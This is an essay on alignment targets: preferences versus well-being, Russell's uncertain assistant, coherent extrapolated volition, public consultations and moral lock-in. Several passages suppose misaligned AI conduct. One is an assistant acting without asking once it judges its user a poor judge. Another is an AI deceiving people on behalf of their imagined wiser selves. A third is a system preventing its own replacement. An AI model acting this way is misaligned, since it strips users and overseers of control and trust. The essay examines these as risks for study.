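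Edelman and colleagues recognise part of this danger, warning that a system that guesses at users' "true" values without clear constraints may impose its own interpretation. They also describe thick models as still mostly theoretical, with few implementations.

### Why a system might defer to its user

The danger of imposing an interpretation is also the best reason for AI systems to keep serving preferences. *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021) names the computer scientist Stuart Russell as a prominent supporter of this approach. In his book *Human Compatible* (2019), Russell proposes that a machine's only aim should be to satisfy human preferences, and that it should begin uncertain about what they are and learn about them from what people do. He means people's preferences about how their whole future goes, so a click or a purchase is only evidence of what they prefer.

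Uncertainty gives the machine a reason to let people stop it. Suppose Rosa's assistant could move her savings into a new account. It estimates a 70% chance that she would value the result at 10, and a 30% chance that she would value it at −15, perhaps because she needs the money soon. Doing nothing is worth 0. Its other options are:

moving the money without asking: 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 15 = 2.5

asking first, if she always judges correctly: 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7

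Asking is better because Rosa will say no exactly when moving the money would be a mistake. For the same reason, the assistant should stop if she tells it to. If the assistant were certain that she would value the change at 10, it would gain nothing by asking.

The result also depends on how well Rosa judges. If she gives the wrong answer 40% of the time, asking is worth 0.7 × 0.6 × 10 − 0.3 × 0.4 × 15 = 2.4. That is slightly less than the value of going ahead without asking her.

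The choice of target therefore matters for safety. If the assistant is trying to satisfy Rosa's preferences, she will usually know more about them than it does. If it is trying to promote her well-being by some other standard, it may conclude that she is a poor judge of it, and by the same arithmetic it should then act without asking. So even someone who denies that well-being consists in preference satisfaction has a reason to want powerful AI systems to aim at preferences. A widely used AI system could apply a mistaken theory of well-being to many millions of people, far more than a town official with the same theory could harm.

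Russell's proposal does not deal with preferences that have adapted to bad conditions. An assistant that understood Lena perfectly would learn that she no longer wants to be a nurse, and might never mention that the nursing school now admits women. A system can also satisfy preferences by changing them, so that people want whatever is easiest to provide.

Part of the solution is for an assistant to use ideas about well-being to inform people, but not to overrule them. It can mention the nursing school to Lena and remind Jack that he asked his doctor for help, then do what they decide. This works less well when an assistant carries out a long task alone and makes hundreds of small choices that nobody has time to review. Even in conversation, an assistant has to choose what to mention, which requires some view of what matters to the person or is good for them.

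### What Anthropic and OpenAI tell their models

Both companies' published guidelines try to combine respect for users' wishes with concern for their well-being, but in different ways. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) describe the character and values that Anthropic wants its models to have. They ask Claude to consider users' immediate wants, deeper goals, unstated standards, autonomy and well-being. If a user wants a bug fixed in a way that Claude thinks is unwise, Claude can say so but should respect the user's decision. It should also give weight to the user's "long-term flourishing", without being paternalistic or dishonest.

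These instructions draw on more than one theory. Askell and Carlsmith say people may rely on Claude in ways they "would endorse on reflection", which is a test of informed preferences. But they also want Claude to use humanity's accumulated wisdom about being a good presence in someone's life, which includes the ideas that flattery and isolation are harmful and that moralising is disrespectful. This is close to Hausman's suggestion that officials can rely on platitudes about well-being without a full theory. Anthropic similarly says in *Societal Impacts* that agreement may be what someone wants to hear and still endanger their long-term well-being.

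OpenAI's guidelines, the Model Spec, give its models less freedom to decide what is good. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes a "chain of command" in which some rules are fixed, while developers and users can change many of the defaults. OpenAI aims to benefit humanity, but it does not want its models to pursue that goal on their own. It says it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level" if it trained them to choose which instructions to obey based on OpenAI's own view of what is good for society. So a model asked for help with a tobacco company's business plan should write it without first demanding an ethical justification.

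However, OpenAI aims for more than answers that users like. It says it intends to optimise answers for "user benefit" rather than for revenue or for time on its site that does users no good. It also wants its models to help users "make their own best decisions" and to offer criticism when appropriate. To tell whether time spent with a chatbot benefits someone, a company needs some idea of what counts as a benefit.

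Neither company claims that its models always behave as intended. The difference between their guidelines would matter most for someone like a widower who talks to an assistant every evening and has stopped seeing his friends. If he has thought about it carefully and says he prefers this, his reliance is acceptable by the test of reflection. But Askell and Carlsmith also ask Claude to show that it cares about people having other sources of support, so Claude might gently bring up his friends. OpenAI's emphasis on autonomy suggests leaving the matter to him, unless those evenings count as time that does him no good. To decide that, OpenAI would have to judge whether he is worse off for spending his evenings this way, even though he is content with them.

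## Whose moral views should a powerful AI system act on?

An assistant that talks to a widower every evening can let him decide how to spend his evenings, but a system that acts for many people often can't leave decisions to each person, because what it does for one affects the others. Suppose an AI system that plans land use for Ingrid's region must decide whether to drain a chain of marshes for farmland. Of 100 residents, 90 would each gain 2 from cheaper food. The other 10 think the draining would be wrong, and each would count it as a loss of 20. If the system treats these moral views as wants, it compares a gain of 180 with a loss of 200 and keeps the marshes. If the 10 each counted the loss as 17 instead, it would drain them, although nothing about the marshes or the food had changed. Such a system follows whichever moral views are most common and most intense, even if they are bigoted.

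The builders could leave moral views out, for the reasons Dworkin and Harsanyi gave, but they would still have to tell the system whose well-being to count. If only the residents count, the system drains the marshes, because nothing offsets the gain of 180. If frogs, herons and people born in the next century count too, the system might keep the marshes, depending on how much weight each gets. Whether a frog's suffering matters is a moral question, and the residents disagree about it. So builders who exclude everybody's moral views still rely on their own when they decide who counts. A town council has the same problem, although residents can vote it out.

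### Serving everyone's preferences

People often ask Stuart Russell whose values he would put into a machine. Noema's *Human-Compatible AI* quotes him as saying that nobody he knows in the field expects to install one universal set of values. The machine he proposes would learn each person's preferences, including Ingrid's view of the marshes and Rosa's wish for a job.

Knowing what each person prefers does not settle what a machine should do when those preferences conflict. In his chapter *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, Russell lists this as an open problem, which includes how to treat the preferences of evil people and of people who mainly want more than their neighbours have, and how to compare one person's preferences with another's. In *Human Compatible* he allows designers to bias the machine cautiously against sadism. That seems right, but it is a moral decision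 by the designers.

Russell thinks the machine should not serve animals' preferences directly. People care about animals, so a machine that serves people will protect animals to some extent, especially if it looks further ahead than people do. If it also counted animals' preferences directly, it would give animals more weight than people do, and he doubts that people have reason to build such a machine.

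If a system served only the citizens of one country and protected foreigners only as far as those citizens cared about them, foreigners would have good reason to fear it, even if most of the citizens wished them well. Animals would be in the same position under Russell's proposal, and factory farming suggests that human concern for them is weak when cruelty makes food cheaper. Russell could reply that a few engineers have no authority to override what nearly everyone wants because of their own opinion about animals. This is a strong argument about who may decide, but animals could still fare badly under his proposal.

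### What people would want after reflection

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write about the dangers of very powerful AI, proposed in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) that such a system should act on what people would want if they knew more and had thought for longer. Like Harsanyi, he would correct people's mistakes about facts, but he would also take account of the kind of person they wish they were. He calls the result their "volition". In one example, Fred decides to kill Steve and tells himself that Steve is a danger to others. His real motive is hatred, which he believes never justifies killing. If Fred were more like the person he wishes he were, his plan would horrify him, so Yudkowsky does not count killing Steve as part of Fred's volition.

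The AI would model everyone alive in this way, including how they would influence one another as they grew wiser, and would act where their wishes agreed. According to a later account of the proposal, Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, nearly everyone would still want not to be killed by an AI that turns the world into paperclips, so the system should prevent that. It should not interfere in matters where people would still disagree, such as pizza toppings. Arbital adds that nobody should try this with the first powerful AI they build, because it is too hard to get right.

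This process treats moral views as opinions that can improve. The AI would count Ingrid's view of the marshes as she would hold it after hearing the best arguments on both sides. If her view rested on a mistake about herons, the AI would not count it. Yudkowsky also suggested that a strong, clear preference held by 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak and confused one held by 60%, and that the AI should need much more agreement to bring something about than to prevent it. He soon came to regard these rules as provisional.

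The proposal's main attraction is that people who disagree about what is right might still agree on a way to find out. Arbital compares them to two physicists who disagree about the mass of the electron. Neither would let the other program a figure into an AI, but both could accept an AI that works it out from the evidence. The comparison depends on the assumption that reflection leads people to similar conclusions, and Adler's ideal advisers might never agree. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) objects to the idea of a hidden goal for humanity that an AI must help us discover. *Positive Alignment* (2026) also avoids assuming that human flourishing leads to one coherent endpoint.

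Arbital argues that the AI should not act where people's wishes don't agree, and that if they agreed on nothing, the builders must have defined reflection badly. This makes disagreement less dangerous. But if wise people remained divided about keeping hens in small cages, an AI that did nothing would leave the hens in the cages.

It would be worse if people agreed on something terrible. Yudkowsky imagines that 80% of humanity would remain selfish however long they reflected. They might vote to let anyone with a computer do anything with it, including creating conscious beings and torturing them. None of the voters would suffer, so only the 20% who care about fairness would object. Yudkowsky accepts that this could happen but still refuses to program the AI with a right that would forbid it. He argues that an AI can learn about rights only from people who believe in them, so programmers who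 gave it a list would impose their own beliefs on everybody else. He expects he would get at least three rights in ten wrong. He would allow at most a "Last Judge", who could look at the outcome and switch the AI off but not alter its plans.

Arbital describes a more elaborate safeguard. The AI would work out what the project's contributors would think after reflection, and give them a yes-or-no vote on the plan for humanity. If they said no, it would try again, leaving out the parts of people's wishes that would ignore everyone else if given the power. This might well prevent the torture, but it gives the builders a moral veto over the rest of humanity. Yudkowsky can fairly say that switching the AI off leaves people no worse off than before, but the veto still relies on the builders' moral views, which the proposal was supposed to make unnecessary.

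*Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) would set firmer limits. It criticizes Yudkowsky's proposal as "volitional all the way down", because an AI following it would deceive people if it concluded that wiser versions of them would approve. The paper would instead require accuracy, honesty, competence and predictable rules, whatever anyone wanted, because almost any aim depends on them. But it concedes that honesty does not serve every aim. If a lie would help people get what they would want after reflection, the only reasons to forbid it are that lying is wrong or that nobody should trust an AI to judge such cases.

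### How the starting point affects the outcome

Even if reflection worked perfectly, someone would have to choose how to combine the results. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has suggested a kind of parliament in which representatives of different views bargain and can use their limited influence on the issues that matter most to them. A few people who care intensely about animals could then win protections for them even if most people were indifferent. But bargainers need to know what happens if they fail to agree. In one version, a randomly chosen participant would then decide everything.

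Suppose 99% of people would create a future worth 1 to everyone, while 1% would sincerely like to create a hell worth −100 to everyone else. For an ordinary person, the random choice is worth:

0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01

That is slightly worse than a future worth nothing, so ordinary people should be willing to give the 1% almost everything in return for not creating the hell. Moral trade is similarly vulnerable to threats, but here nobody has to bluff. In a note added to the Arbital page in 2023, Yudkowsky credits Thomas Cederborg with this objection and agrees that it rules out the random choice as a starting point.

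The builders also have to choose whose wishes to model. Arbital argues for including all living humans but not other mammals. Its reasons are that we might be wrong that other mammals matter, that their wishes might turn out to be bizarre, and that people who care about them can use some of their own influence to protect them. Arbital admits that the first two reasons would equally support modelling only the builders. The remaining argument is mainly political, since other mammals cannot withdraw their support from the project or resent their exclusion. But babies can't do that either. Arbital includes them partly because ignoring powerless people seems unkind, and it is hard to see why that reason should apply only to humans.

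A commenter on the same page lists other groups someone might defend, such as everyone who has ever lived, or living people weighted by their present influence. None of these is a neutral choice, and Yudkowsky acknowledges that "The decision to hand decisions to humanity is still a decision."

### Principles for people who disagree

Gabriel wants builders to find fair principles that people with different moral beliefs could each endorse on reflection, rather than to discover the true morality. He suggests looking for ideas that many traditions already share, such as human rights, or asking what people would choose behind a veil of ignorance. He also considers voting or another social choice rule. On this approach, a moral view counts as a reason for or against a principle. Ingrid would have to offer her neighbours reasons they could accept, and the strength of her feelings would not matter.

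However, people also disagree about what is fair. Neuman (2026) points out in *Justice After Identity* that Harsanyi and Rawls drew different conclusions from the veil of ignorance. Suppose one policy gives 90 people a benefit of 10 each and another 10 people a benefit of 1 each, while a second policy gives all 100 people 8 each. Harsanyi's chooser has an equal chance of being anyone and maximises the expected benefit, so prefers the first policy, by 9.1 to 8. A chooser who gives priority to the worst-off, as Rawls recommends, prefers the second. Neither chooser considers the herons unless the builders include herons among those the chooser could be.

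Gabriel could reply that people often accept a fair procedure even when they dislike its result, and that agreement on a few basic rights would rule out the worst conduct. Both points are plausible, but basic rights don't settle what a land-use system should do about a marsh, and people who think the procedure left out someone who matters have no reason to call it fair.

Another possibility is to look for a middle ground, a weaker claim that both sides can accept. George and Ozaki (2025), in *On Middle Grounds for Preference Statements*, consider two people who disagree about an accident. One would save 1 adult and 4 children rather than 2 adults, 3 children and 3 dogs, while the other would do the reverse. If the second group had no dogs, both people might accept that saving the first group is at least as good, since the second person may have chosen the second group because of the dogs.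 But George and Ozaki prove that some disagreements have no middle ground and that others have more than one. Where there is more than one, someone would have to choose between them.

If argument and compromise both fail, the builders could hold a vote. Arrow's theorem limits what any voting rule can do, but Neuman's objection is more direct: most people in a society may support a discriminatory policy, and their support does not make it just. A defender of voting can answer that everyone can see who made the decision, and that voters can reverse it later. This is an advantage over an engineer's private judgment if the people harmed by the decision have a vote and the system allows them to reverse it.

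### Asking the public

Researchers and companies have tried to find out what large numbers of people think AI systems should do. In 2016 a group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology launched the Moral Machine, an online game that asked visitors which of two groups a driverless car should spare if it could not stop. By 2018, Edmond Awad and colleagues had collected about 40 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. Visitors tended to save humans over animals, but they spared dogs slightly more often than criminals. They also tended to save more lives over fewer and the young over the old, though the preference for the young was weaker in many Asian countries.

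Awad and colleagues called these answers preferences, but they are closer to judgments, because the visitors had nothing to gain from either group's survival. Visitors were not asked for their reasons, so a considered view about criminals could not be distinguished from a prejudice. Popular answers can also conflict with principles that a government wants to uphold. In 2017, for example, a German ethics commission said that self-driving cars must not choose between people by age.

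*Collective Constitutional AI* (2024) describes an experiment in which Anthropic and its partners asked about 1,000 Americans to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on one another's proposals. They turned the rules with broad support into a written constitution and trained a model to follow it. About half of the ideas in the public's constitution matched those in the one Anthropic had written for its own model. The model trained on the public's rules showed less bias in nine social categories than a model trained on Anthropic's, and did about as well on tests of language and mathematics.

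These participants were mostly making judgments, because they proposed rules for a chatbot that other people would use. The researchers kept only rules supported by groups who tended to vote differently. This is a sensible way to write a constitution that most people can accept, but it makes the constitution least informative about the questions that divide people, and a powerful AI system would still have to act on some of those questions.

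OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a consultation on the Model Spec, the company's guidelines for its models. About 1,000 people in 19 countries each reviewed between 5 and 20 requests to a chatbot. They ranked four possible answers to each request by their own preference and explained their choices. OpenAI then had one of its models rank the same answers according to the Model Spec. The two rankings agreed about 80% of the time. Most of the disagreements concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

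This exercise came closer to collecting wants. OpenAI says it was looking for individual preferences on specific requests, and that participants did not have to weigh one principle against another. Someone could favour an answer containing erotica, for example, without considering children's safety. The written explanations probably included moral judgments too, but the company did not go back to participants to check the changes it drew from these explanations. OpenAI's own staff decided which changes to adopt, and they were less willing to change its highest-ranking rules.

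### Do people give the same answer twice?

None of these three exercises was designed to repeat its questions to the same people, and OpenAI acknowledges that its methods do not capture how people's principles change over time. In *On the Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people which of two patients should get the only available kidney, and repeated the questions in ten sessions over two weeks. In controversial cases, people changed their answers around 10–18% of the time. They changed them more often when they found the decision difficult.

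Changes of this size can matter when opinion is closely divided. Suppose 100 people favour the first patient by 52 to 48, and each has a 15% chance of giving the opposite answer next week. There is then about a 30% chance that next week's majority will favour the second patient. With 1,000 people and the same percentages, the chance is still about 10%.

Someone who changes their answer may have thought of something new, so the change is not always a sign of carelessness. If the builders of an AI system are collecting people's judgments, they should want to know which answer people would defend after thinking about both, which they cannot learn from a single survey.

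AI models can also make a divided public look united. Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Who Gets the Kidney?*, compared people's answers to 14 such choices with those of eight models, most of them released in 2024 or 2025. People went against the majority in 17% of their answers, while the models, asked about each choice 60 times, went against their own usual answer between 0.2% and 6% of the time. One person might be just as consistent as a model, but a single model may advise very many people. Some models leaned the opposite way from most people, for example by favouring the patient with fewer dependants. Training the models on a small number of human decisions brought their choices closer to people's and made them express more indecision, though still not in quite the way people do.

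### Answers as evidence

Kierans, Dutt and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Evaluations of AI Moral Reasoning Still Miss Half of the Picture*, distinguish predicting what a population will judge from applying a moral principle correctly. A model can do either without the other. It might correctly predict that nearly everyone cares about harm and still be unable to work out what that concern implies, because a utilitarian adds up the harms to everyone, whereas a follower of Kant refuses to use one person merely as a means, whatever the total harm.

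Neuman concludes from this kind of gap that people's preferences are evidence about how an AI system should behave, but that "they are not its final standard". His reasons are mostly familiar, such as that people may be misinformed or have adapted to oppression. He suggests using Rawls's method of reflective equilibrium, in which people adjust their general principles and their judgments about particular cases until the two fit together. A survey would be one of the things they consider. If 80% of respondents approved of a rule that hurt a minority, the system's builders would have a reason to look at the arguments for it, but not yet a reason to adopt it.

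This lets a system take moral views into account without adding them up. The planning system could treat the 10 residents' opposition as a sign that it may have overlooked something about the marshes, and examine their reasons without deciding whether their conviction is worth 17 or 20. To test whether a system applies its principles evenly, Neuman also suggests that researchers describe invented groups, such as the "Orins" and the "Belans", and check whether it treats them as it treats familiar groups in the same circumstances.

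But Neuman's view, which treats moral judgments as evidence, depends on some idea of when those judgments are reliable, just as Hausman's evidential view of well-being depended on some idea of what is good for people. Neuman admits that there is no neutral way to decide whose voices should count for more, so he would have AI systems advise while accountable institutions and the people affected make the decisions. This is a good answer for a system that writes reports for a council, but it is much less help with one that carries out thousands of decisions before anyone reads a report.

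### Fixing today's views in place

Arbital suggests that if the ancient Greeks had been able to instruct a superintelligent AI, they might have asked for glorious deaths in battle, and later generations would have had to live with the result. People today may be making mistakes just as serious. Yudkowsky expects future people to look back on some ordinary modern practice with the horror we feel at slavery.

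An AI system's plans are hard to check because even good changes can shock people. Yudkowsky imagines showing the America of 2000 to Americans of 1800, and thinks even most abolitionists would have recoiled from interracial marriage. Builders who reject any plan that shocks them could block real moral progress, but if they approve plans without looking, they could miss a disaster. Checking plans seems safer while nobody knows how to build such a system reliably, though it gives the builders' present views more influence.

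Companies now replace their models often, so a mistaken value in one model need not last. But it could last if a system became powerful enough to prevent its own replacement, or if most people took moral advice from similar models and gradually stopped disagreeing. Neuman worries that training already reduces the variety of moral opinion by rewarding cautious, agreeable language. Moore and Gottlieb give an extreme example in their lecture slides, *Alignment*: someone publishes a proof about the existence of God that is so compelling that nobody can ever again decide the question for themselves.

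Another of their examples is releasing a parasite that drives a malaria-carrying mosquito to extinction, so that nobody in the future could bring the insect back even if they wanted to. One response to such cases is to have AI systems avoid irreversible actions while people still disagree. The region can still drain the marshes next year, but it may never be able to restore them once they are drained. A cautious system would therefore keep the marshes for now, without having to decide whether Ingrid is right. But waiting can also harm people. Rosa would go another year without a job, and in the mosquito case, people would die of malaria while the system waited.
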